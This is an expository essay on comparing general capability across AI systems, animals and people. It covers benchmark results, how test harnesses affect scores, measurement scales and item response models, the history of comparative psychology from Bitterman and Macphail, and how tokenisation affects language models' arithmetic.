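# Comparing general capability across AI architectures, animals and humans without a shared scale

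## What a comparison between unlike systems requires

Comparing general capability means judging whether one system can do more than another across a wide range of tasks. The systems may be AI programs of different designs, animals of different species, or people. AI companies, journalists and governments make such comparisons when they call a new model more capable than the last one or announce that AI has reached human level. Psychologists who study animals have made them for over a century. No instrument measures capability directly, so anyone making a comparison has to infer it from test scores.

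Two tests on which people and AI models have come out in opposite orders show how that argument can go wrong. GPQA consists of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, with web access and more than half an hour per question on average. Experts in the field reached 65%, and blind guessing among the four options would yield 25%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on members of the public, at least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten players, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In mid-2026 OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol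 scored 95.2% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 of the science questions, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. These results leave open whether the model was more or less capable than an ordinary person.

The puzzles are only loosely "easy for people". All ten players solved one of the public games, but only two of fourteen solved another. An earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, uses static puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, found that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, while the best AI systems scored 3%. Models have since caught up. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in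 September 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. When one system leads on every test, we can call it better on those tests without further theory. We can't do that when two systems rank in opposite orders on two tests, and the less alike the systems are, the more reason there is to expect this.

### Capability, performance and constructs

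*Performance* is what a system does on a given test under given conditions. *Capability* is what it can reliably do under conditions that let it show the ability. Cognitive scientists make nearly the same distinction between performance and competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition for machine learning, in which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". Requiring reliable success rules out lucky hits. Harding and Sharadin also require that the success not be a coincidence, which rules out answers the model has merely memorised.

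GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the puzzle games partly reflected the settings it ran with, not just its ability. Eight of eleven people finished the game code-named cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard solved any level beyond the first. The score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and another that condensed the record of a long game. With both on, the same model solved all six levels of cd82, and its score on the benchmark tripled.

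Settings like these belong to the *harness*, the instructions, tools and software through which a model runs in a test or in use. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With reasoning effort set to "low", the model scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the second. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, because the first compares models through one minimal interface and the second measures how well a model does with the features its maker built for it.

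Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, explain why more testing does not remove a gap of this kind. Most AI evaluations report an average score, and so follow classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. Over many questions the errors cancel and the average approaches the true score. AI systems, Jo and Wilson argue, also make errors that depend systematically on the test situation, so the sum needs more terms:

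score = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

If the evaluator uses the same wording, settings and context for every question, adding questions shrinks only the last term. A thousand more puzzle games in the standard harness would have produced a more precise estimate of the same low score.

Even a score free of such effects can mislead about what it measures. A *construct* is the ability or trait that a test's designers want to measure, such as reasoning or short-term memory. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care whether a model can do mathematics, and hardly anyone cares about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a high score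 "may be irrelevant or even misleading" when validity is low.

The first ARC test had a weakness of this sort. It was designed to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem without special knowledge. In the 2020 competition the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, and Chollet and colleagues report that the successful entries mostly used brute-force search through possible programs. Nearly half the test may therefore have been solvable with computing power, without the kind of reasoning it was meant to measure. GPQA has a different problem, since a question about organic chemistry requires both remembered facts and reasoning, and a percentage score does not separate them. People often describe both GPQA and the ARC tests as tests of reasoning. If they measure largely different constructs, a person can lead on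 one and a model on the other without contradiction, and a claim that either is "more capable" has to specify the ability being compared.

### Better, twice as far ahead, twice as capable

Even if the tests are valid, the claims their scores can support depend on the type of scale, in a classification that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. Ranking three days at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius as cool, warm and hot gives an *ordinal* scale, which shows only which days are hotter. The Celsius figures form an *interval* scale, on which differences have meaning. The step from 20 to 40 is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the three days are at 50, 68 and 104. But the 20-degree day is not twice as hot as the 10-degree day, because zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Saying "twice as hot" requires a *ratio* scale, such as kelvin,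 on which zero means none of the quantity. In kelvin, the 20-degree day is about 3.5% hotter than the 10-degree day. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses the same comparison to explain that two versions of a ratio scale of AI ability could differ only in their unit, as kelvin and rankine do, and not in where they put zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

"B is more capable than A" requires only an ordinal scale. "C is twice as far ahead of A as B is" requires an interval scale, and "C is twice as capable as A" requires a ratio scale. Report writers can easily move from one kind of claim to another. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder called this nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. That is correct for the scores, but it would be a claim about capability only if zero on the benchmark meant no capability and every point stood for an equal amount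 of it.

Scores on that benchmark also depend partly on convention. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, and ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median one, which raised scores slightly. Human intelligence tests have no natural zero either. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games* notes that test scores only place a person relative to the human population, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

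### Putting unlike systems on one scale

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as a mapping from relations among things to relations among numbers. If one system is at least as capable as another, its number should be at least as high. The systems must therefore have a consistent order before they can be given numbers, and finding that order requires tasks that connect them. The simplest way to connect them is to give them all the same test. If the tests differ, they need a link, such as shared items or a group of test-takers who have taken both. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* gives an example from LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows over time. Some of its 72 models attempted only the first 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems, so their raw percentages are not directly comparable with those of models that attempted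 all of them. Similarly, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that a human baseline, the measured performance of a defined group of people, loses much of its use once a harder benchmark replaces the one they took.

The scale also needs a unit, and percentages make a poor one, because a percentage mixes the ability of the test-taker with the difficulty of the questions. An *item response model* separates the two. In its basic form, the chance that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

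P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are positions on the same line. Where they are equal, the chance of success is one half. The number *a*, the item's discrimination, sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. With *a* = 1, three systems would do as follows on an easy and a hard item:

| | Easy item (difficulty 0) | Hard item (difficulty 2) |
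|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 0) | 50% | 12% |
| System B (ability 1) | 73% | 27% |
| System C (ability 2) | 88% | 50% |

The three systems, A, B and C, are equally spaced in ability. On the easy item, B scores 23 percentage points higher than A, and C scores 15 points higher than B. On the hard item, the gains are 15 and 23 points. A tester who looked only at percentages could report that progress was slowing if the test contained the easy item, or speeding up if it contained the hard one.

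Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero on the ability scale is arbitrary and C is not "twice as capable" as B. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) summarises a dispute over whether equal steps on the scale mean anything. Defenders point out that in a model like this one, each one-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, here about 2.7. Critics reply that one could stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that keeps the order, adjust the formula to match, and fit the data just as well. They conclude that the data support the ranking, but the spacing comes from the choice of formula.

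A single line of this kind also cannot represent the results for the person and GPT-5.6 Sol. On such a line, a test-taker with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item (so long as *a* is positive). But the puzzle games would place the person above the model, while the science questions would place the model above the person. The test-takers may differ in more than one ability, which some item response models allow for. Or the scores may not mean the same thing for both kinds of test-taker, which psychometricians call a failure of measurement invariance.

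Researchers often use *factor analysis* to find out how many abilities are needed to explain a set of scores. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, meaning how far those who do well on one also do well on the other. The analyst then fits a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely it follows a factor. With a single factor, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The calculation does not identify what a factor represents. Kearns found that the dominant factor in one large set of language-model scores appeared to represent model size rather than the ability earlier researchers had hoped to find. The correlations also describe differences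 only among the test-takers in the table, so a factor that appears among people may not appear among language models.

### The systems and an older science of comparison

Nearly all large language models use the *transformer* architecture. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, and at each step they can draw directly on all the text within a fixed limit. *Recurrent networks* and *state-space models* read a sequence in order and keep a running summary, usually of fixed size. They cannot recover information that the summary drops. *Reinforcement-learning agents* learn by acting in an environment and receiving rewards, and some do not process language.

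Many current tests evaluate a model together with its harness. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists each pair as one row in its results table because the harness's search strategy, tools and error recovery contribute substantially to the score. ARC Prize does the same for runs in which GPT-6 Astra could write and execute its own code, which the human players could not do. People can follow spoken instructions, but they get bored; ARC Prize paid its players about $130 a session and $5 for each game they solved. Animals cannot follow verbal instructions, so an experimenter usually has to convey the task through rewards.

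Comparative psychology, now often called comparative cognition, studies how different species take in, store and use information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a typical problem. Western scrub jays hide food and later seem to remember what they hid, where and when. Cuttlefish appear to keep track of their meals in a similar way, although their lineage split from that of the jays more than 550 million years ago. To say that both have the same kind of memory, a researcher has to infer it from the behaviour of two very different bodies and rule out simpler explanations in each. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI research faces the same problem and the same two errors. Researchers can deny an ability that a system has because the test does not suit it, or credit it with one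 it lacks because it found another way to succeed.

The parallel with animal research is limited because language models share no ancestry with humans. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, which gives researchers some reason to expect similar abilities to rest on similar mechanisms. A language model learned from text that people wrote, so its answers can closely resemble theirs even when the process behind them is quite different.

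## Contextual variables in animal research: why failure may not show inability

A goldfish may fail a learning problem because it lacks the ability to solve it, because it has eaten too recently to want the reward, or because it has trouble telling the two targets apart. Hunger and visibility are what psychologists call *contextual variables*, features of a test situation that change performance without changing the ability being tested. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles had the same kind of effect. Animal researchers have argued for sixty years about how to tell such effects from differences in ability.

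### From Bitterman's worry to Macphail's null hypothesis

The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman introduced the idea in 1965, when many of his colleagues assumed that animals differ in intelligence only by degree. His *Scientific American* article that year, *The Evolution of Intelligence*, described experiments on animals from fish to monkeys that suggested differences in kind. Some of them used serial reversal, in which an animal learns which of two targets gives a reward and the experimenter then swaps the targets repeatedly. Rats usually learn each new swap faster than the last, but Bitterman's fish did not improve.

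Before crediting the rats with something that fish lack, Bitterman considered whether the two species had faced unequal conditions, "such as sensory demand, motor demand, degree of hunger, or attractiveness of reward". Sensory demand is high if the animal struggles to perceive the stimuli, and motor demand is high if the response is awkward for its body. Hunger and the appeal of the reward affect how hard it tries. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote this passage and Bitterman's doubt about whether anyone could ever rule out every such variable.

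Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, thought that nobody had ruled out contextual variables as the explanation for differences in performance between non-human vertebrates. He pointed out in 1985 that there is no finite list of these variables, so an experimenter can never rule them all out. After surveying experiments on vertebrates, Macphail (1987) concluded in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that researchers should accept the *null hypothesis* that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence until someone proves otherwise. He meant that no species has a mechanism of intelligence that another lacks (a qualitative difference), and that none uses a shared mechanism more efficiently (a quantitative difference). He exempted humans because they have language.

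Macphail argued partly from the burden of proof. Species are known to differ in their eyes, limbs and appetites, but whether they differ in intellect is in dispute. If either kind of difference could explain a failure, researchers are not justified in choosing intellect. Past mistakes also supported his case, because researchers had repeatedly denied a capacity to some species and then found it. Bitterman himself withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve at reversals. In 1981 Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons did much worse than rats in a radial maze, where food lies at the end of each arm and an efficient animal visits every arm once. Macphail suspected that the test conditions were responsible and advised suspending judgement. Roberts and Van Veldhuizen then made small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

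The journal printed Macphail's article alongside commentaries from other researchers, most of them hostile. The linguist Derek Bickerton asked why, if a frog is as intelligent as a dog, nobody trains pet frogs to fetch. The neuroscientists Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the headstone of comparative psychology". Horace Barlow, who worked on vision, made the more basic objection that without an agreed scale of intelligence, nobody could claim either that species differ in how much they have or that they are equal.

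Timothy Johnston objected to Macphail's definition of intelligence. Macphail had imagined two birds that do equally well on every laboratory problem, though only one of them learns songs. He would have called them equally intelligent, reasoning that song learning must then be irrelevant to general ability. Johnston replied that this excludes any specialised talent in advance, so it is unsurprising to find that intelligence is the same across species. Even if Macphail's hypothesis were true, animals could still differ greatly in what they can do.

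### Failures that a change of procedure reversed

Experiments on whether pigeons have a concept of sameness show how much results can depend on procedure. In a matching-to-sample task, a pigeon faces three keys. The middle key shows a sample, such as a circle, and the side keys show a circle and a vertical line. Pecking the side key that matches the sample earns food. Pigeons can learn this, but a correct peck does not reveal how the bird chose. It may have memorised which side to peck for each display, learned a separate rule for each sample, such as "after a circle, peck the circle", or learned to peck whatever matches. Only the last rule works with stimuli the bird has never seen, so experimenters follow the training with a transfer test on new stimuli, such as red and green keys.

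Infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and then stayed at that level through their first 24 trials with new stimuli. Early experiments on pigeons found little or no convincing transfer. In one, birds that had learned with red and green did well with yellow and blue, but this was not convincing evidence of transfer because pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green.

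In 1997 Wright varied how many times a pigeon had to peck the sample. Birds that made no pecks or one peck failed to transfer, while those that made 10 or 20 succeeded, and the 20-peck group did as well with new stimuli as with old ones. Colombo and Scarf attribute the effect to what the bird sees. When the bird doesn't have to peck, all three keys light up together, and nothing marks the middle one as a sample. When it has to peck 20 times, it responds to the sample alone for some time before the side keys light up.

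Colombo, Cottle and Frost then tried the 20-peck procedure in 2003, and to their surprise their pigeons failed. They noticed that they had trained their birds with two stimuli, while Wright had used three. With *n* stimuli there are 2*n*(*n* − 1) possible displays, because any of the *n* can be the sample, any of the others can be the wrong choice, and the right answer can be on either side. Two stimuli therefore make 4 displays and three make 12. A pigeon can plausibly memorise 4 displays, but 12 are much harder to memorise, which favours learning the general rule. A new group trained with three stimuli and 20 pecks transferred very well.

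| Pecks at the sample | Two training stimuli | Three training stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Little or no convincing transfer in early studies | No transfer (Wright) |
| 20 | No transfer (Colombo, Cottle and Frost) | Transfer (both studies) |

Monkeys had succeeded with a single response to the sample and two training stimuli. Once both variables were adjusted for the pigeons, their transfer scores were indistinguishable from the monkeys'. Both species transferred to a new colour and a new shape, but not to two new shapes. This shared failure is better evidence of a common strategy than the matching scores are, because two unrelated strategies would be less likely to fail on the same stimuli. However, the comparison is between two separate experiments, and Colombo took part in both.

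A sudden change of format can also hide what an animal knows. Scarf and Colombo taught pigeons to peck four stimuli in a fixed order, A, B, C, D, and tested whether they knew that B comes before C. Pigeons had done poorly on middle pairs like this in the standard test, which replaces the familiar list with a mixture of all possible pairs. Scarf and Colombo mixed four B–C trials into a session of 36 ordinary ones. All four birds did very well over 16 such trials.

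An animal may do poorly on a test because the test doesn't suit its senses. Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, describes experiments on learning to learn, in which an animal solves a long series of two-choice problems and should eventually need only one trial to learn which object is rewarded. Monkeys rose from about 65% correct on the second trial of a problem to about 98% after some 60 problems. Rats reached only about 75% on trials two to ten after 78 problems. But the objects differed in appearance, and rats rely heavily on smell. When other experimenters used odours, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys.

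In an *invisible displacement* test, the experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the animal the empty container. Dogs often searched in the wrong place, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of a hidden object. Voudouris and colleagues report that the dogs were following the container, and that later studies with several other measures suggest dogs can track hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models that fail at long sums because of how they split numbers into chunks.

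### Why one result cannot separate ability from context

The item response model in the previous section calculated the chance of success from ability and difficulty alone. With a term for context, and with the discrimination *a* set to 1, it becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A + C − D)))

where A is the animal's ability, D is the difficulty of the task and C is the effect of context. Let C be zero under the best conditions for that species, so that poor visibility or a dull reward makes it negative. Suppose that D is 0, and that rats succeed on 73% of trials and goldfish on 27%. Working backwards, A + C must be 1 for the rats and −1 for the goldfish. The test reveals only these sums, and many pairs of numbers would produce them:

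| Explanation | Rats: A, C | Goldfish: A, C |
|---|---|---|
| Rats are more able | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Both are equally able, but the test suits rats | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |
| Goldfish are more able, but the test suits them very badly | 1, 0 | 2, −3 |

Every row gives the same predictions, 73% and 27%. Adding any amount to a species' ability and subtracting the same amount from its context term leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Testing more goldfish would not solve it, just as testing GPT-5.6 Sol on more puzzle games would not have corrected its low score.

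Adding tasks may not help either. If every task relies on vision, a species with poor eyesight has the same handicap in all of them, and its results look exactly like those of a less able species. If the handicap varies by task, each new task adds one score and one unknown handicap for each species. Distinguishing a handicap from lower ability requires information from outside the scores, or an experiment that deliberately changes C.

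### Bitterman's remedy and its limits

Nobody knows how to make contextual variables, such as hunger and reward, equal for every species. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, asks how an experimenter could make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or compare the value of food pellets to a rat with that of worms to a goldfish. His alternative is *systematic variation*, in which the experimenter runs the same problem at several levels of hunger, then with several rewards, and so on, and checks whether the result changes.

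The context term, C, combines the effect of hunger, *h*, and the effect of everything else, *r*, so the sum becomes A + h + r − D. If the experimenter changes only the hunger, any change in performance must come from *h*, because the other terms stay the same. If goldfish do equally badly at every level of hunger tested, hunger within that range does not explain their failure. If they do better when hungrier, the experimenter can keep increasing their hunger until they stop improving. Because C is never above zero in this scheme, the best result gives a minimum for ability. If the fish improve from 27% to 73% at some level of hunger, their ability must be at least 1, whatever the effect of the other conditions.

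The method cannot recover *r*. A fish that fails at every level of hunger may still be struggling to see the target, and varying the lighting as well would leave some other condition untested. An animal's successes can therefore establish a lower bound on its ability, but its failures can't establish an upper bound. Even the lower bound assumes that no condition lets the animal succeed without the ability, for example by reading cues from the experimenter, as the horse Clever Hans did.

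Bitterman also compared patterns within each species, which avoids part of the problem. Rats that get food on a random half of trials usually keep responding for longer after the food stops than rats that got it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern. Bitterman describes an experiment in which the fish that had always got food kept responding longer at both moderate and strong hunger, so a difference in hunger probably does not explain the contrast with rats. Any ability or handicap that affects both groups of a species equally cancels out in these comparisons, so the result can show that fish and rats respond differently to reward but not which species is more capable.

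Thorough systematic variation requires many animals. Four variables at three levels each make 81 combinations, so testing ten animals in each would take 810 animals per species. Testing one variable at a time takes fewer animals but can miss the combination that matters. Pigeons failed with 20 pecks and two stimuli, and they failed with one peck and three stimuli. If an experimenter had started from one peck and two stimuli and changed only one condition at a time, they would have concluded that neither made a difference. Bitterman recognised that variables interact and that researchers would be tempted to sample only some of the combinations, at the risk of sampling too few. Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, still teaches systematic variation as a way to weigh rival explanations, but Macphail noted that few investigators had used it.

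Even a long series of failures may not show that an animal lacks an ability. When experimenters cut rats' reward from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats slowed to below the speed of rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Macphail suspected that the test conditions explained the difference, because rats also fail to show the effect in some set-ups, such as a runway with sugar water as the reward. Bitterman replied that goldfish had failed with pellets, live worms and liquid food, and with several kinds of response. He added that the effect appears in monkeys, chimpanzees and marsupials but not in toads or turtles, as one would expect if it evolved in an ancestor of birds and mammals. This pattern across species makes it less likely that the procedure caused the failures, but it doesn't show whether the animals that fail lack an ability to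 learn or something else.

### The same task for every species, or an adapted one

Giving every species an identical task holds the task constant, but not the other factors that can affect performance. MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species the same two tests of self-control. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another and had to resist searching the old place. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, point out that this test also requires an animal to follow human hands. New Caledonian crows did badly at first, but after practice at tracking hands, they did about as well as great apes.

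Adapting the task can remove such handicaps, but the experimenter then has to show that the new version is no easier. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss described experimenters who, when species B fails, alter the task until it succeeds and then conclude that it has the same capacity as species A. But the alteration may have let species B succeed without that capacity. In the notation above, the experimenter meant to raise C but may have lowered D instead. Bastos and Taylor give an example where it is hard to know which happened. Apes had to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap, and they learned much faster when they could use a tool to pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. Pulling may be less awkward, or it may make the problem easier to understand.

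The pigeon experiments are stronger in this respect because the birds still had to choose correctly among stimuli they had never seen, and memorising could not have prepared them for that. But adding the third training stimulus removed a handicap only if the more varied training exposed a concept the pigeons already had, and it may instead have taught them the concept.

Bastos and Taylor suggest first giving each species a simpler *baseline* task that uses the same equipment and the same kind of response. If an animal passes the baseline but fails the real test, the equipment is less likely to be the cause. For example, several mammals can follow a reward that moves in plain view between hiding places but fail when it moves inside a container, and Bastos and Taylor take this as evidence of a cognitive limit. But the plain-view test normally has no moving container, so passing it does not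 show that an animal can cope with one. Voudouris and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a container impaired dogs even on the plain-view test. A good baseline therefore has to include every feature of the real test except the one that demands the ability.

### Whether any result could refute the null hypothesis

To accept a proposed difference, Macphail wanted to see one species fail repeatedly under systematically varied conditions, and in 1987 he thought that no proposal had enough such failures. Edmund Fantino, in a largely sympathetic commentary on Macphail's article, doubted that any data could refute the hypothesis and called it "almost inviolate in principle". A defender can always attribute the remaining gap to *r*. Andreas Elepfandt argued that if there had been too little testing to establish a difference, there had also been too little to establish equality, and that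 researchers had rigorously tested fewer than 1% of vertebrate species. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss wanted claims of similarity to face the same scrutiny as claims of difference. Zentall treats the hypothesis as a challenge to find the conditions that suit each animal, but admits that an experimenter cannot be sure when the search is over.

Bastos and Taylor try to draw a testable prediction from the idea that species differ only in how well the conditions suit them. If that were so, they argue, performance should differ more between distant relatives, whose senses and habits differ more. But great apes, crows and parrots all pass the invisible displacement test, while lemurs, which are closer relatives of apes, and ring doves, which are closer relatives of crows and parrots, do not. The argument depends on relatedness being a good guide to how well a test suits an animal. It may not be, since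 a parrot could be better suited than a lemur to a game with cups and hidden food.

They also cite a result that is harder to attribute to contextual variables. Members of the crow family that store food did better on a spatial task than members that do not, but the two groups did about equally well on a colour task. General differences in hunger or willingness to work should have affected both tasks. A defender of the null hypothesis would have to find a handicap that affects the birds that don't store food only on spatial tasks.

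Like Macphail, Colombo and Scarf see no evidence that any vertebrate species has a mechanism that others lack. But unlike him, they think species differ in degree, and they locate the difference in the contextual variables themselves. A monkey shows the matching concept under many conditions, whereas a pigeon needs 20 pecks and three stimuli. The less adjustment an animal needs, the more flexible its behaviour, and they would call this flexibility intelligence.

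Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) invited others to reassess Macphail. In their editorial in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, they report that virtually all the contributors agreed that there are no differences in kind, but most rejected his claim that there are none in degree. They note that whether differences in degree appear depends on the measure. Birds often reach the same final level as primates, which supports Macphail, but they may take longer to reach it. Schubiger and colleagues compiled a very long list of contextual variables and raised the possibility that even the differences in degree would disappear if researchers accounted for all of these variables.

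Colombo and Scarf's proposal has the advantage that experimenters can observe how much adjustment an animal needs, unlike its performance under perfect conditions. But adjustments are always made to some starting procedure. Pigeons needed two changes to a version of the matching task on which monkeys had already succeeded. If the learning-to-learn experiments had begun with odours, the rats would have needed no special treatment, and the monkeys might have needed a new procedure. Counting adjustments would therefore rank species fairly only if the starting procedure favoured none of them.

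## Test conditions that favour one AI architecture over another

AI systems have contextual variables too. A model's score can depend on how text reaches it, what instructions it gets and how long it may work before answering, and some of these conditions suit one design better than another, as odours suited rats. AI testers can vary test conditions more easily than Bitterman could. He would have needed hundreds of animals per species to vary them systematically and thoroughly, but a tester can run fresh copies of one model under every combination of conditions, and no run affects the next. Testers also often know how the system works, so they can sometimes calculate what it can't do.

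### How numbers and pictures reach a model

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. If "578" is a single token, the model has to learn in training that it contains a 5, a 7 and an 8, because the token itself doesn't show this. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models gave each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

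Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed how these cuts can spoil a sum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas people who add on paper line up the digits from the right. For 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the two methods give these tokens:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
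| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

With cuts from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it (in other sums, the column to the right may carry a 1). With cuts from the left, the first column gives 830 + 352 = 1182, and a 1 carried from the second column makes it 1183, which is one digit too long for a token. The model has to write 118 and start its next token with the 3, which puts every later digit out of line with the numbers above.

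Commas make the tokeniser split numbers from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs and hash marks in the same places worked about as well, so the benefit didn't depend on commas being familiar. Separators that kept the splits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens weren't the cause. When the answer was longer than both numbers, as it is here, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right without separators. In 91% of the sums, it got the first three digits right and the fourth, the leftover digit, wrong, which would be unlikely if it simply couldn't add.

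Both models date from 2023, and later results are mixed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with multi-digit tokens and one with single-digit tokens all scored at least 98.5% on simple addition. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did at least as well with correctly placed commas as with plain digits, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on formatted sums. Adding commas to every problem to make a test fairer would therefore help some models and handicap another.

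The comma experiments suggest that tokenisation keeps a model from using an ability it already has, but it can also affect what a model learns. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out that a model that writes 578 as one token must predict all three digits at once, so an error in training doesn't show which digit was wrong, whereas a model that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately gets a correction for each. They trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and independently varied the tokenisation of the question and the answer. Models that wrote the answer in single digits learned quickly and reliably, however the question was tokenised.

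Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens cause the difference, but the question's tokens probably mattered too. Among their best-trained models, those that read and wrote whole numbers got 85.3% of sums right, while those that read digits and wrote whole numbers got 98.9%. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a starker difference in six-digit addition. A model with three-digit tokens learned to represent properties such as whether a number is even and what its last digit is, but a model with a single token for most six-digit numbers learned neither.

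Researchers rarely report these test conditions. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models tokenised numbers, while 69% compared models with different tokenisation schemes without mentioning the difference.

In an ARC puzzle, a person sees coloured shapes, while a language model usually gets rows of digits and has to work out which cells lie above one another. Giving the model an image instead is not necessarily fairer. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated the naturalness of sentences. Showing a picture first had little effect on people's ratings but moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can disregard the picture, whereas a model processes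 it together with the sentence.

### Instructions, examples and answer formats

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested seven transformers on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man", not "keys". The models were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" but fell below chance with them. People generally did better than the models on the longer sentences.

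Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He gave each of two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, two solved examples. Lappin reports that the smaller version then did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the sentence types. Lampinen noted that two examples contain less information than the people's instructions did. He also used different models from those Lakretz used, so comparing their studies does not isolate the effect of the examples. But both Chinchilla models improved significantly when he changed only the prompt, giving them eight examples instead of two.

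Later researchers tried deeper nesting, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", which has two levels. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) found that GPT-4 remained accurate at three or four levels, although people struggle with more than one. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested up to six levels by asking who did what to whom. Three models answering without extra reasoning fell from about 80% correct at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. The study's 24 volunteers scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% on plausible sentences at levels one to four. Only three people saw each sentence, and nobody saw more than one sentence, so they had no chance to practise. The human scores are too uncertain to rank people against the models.

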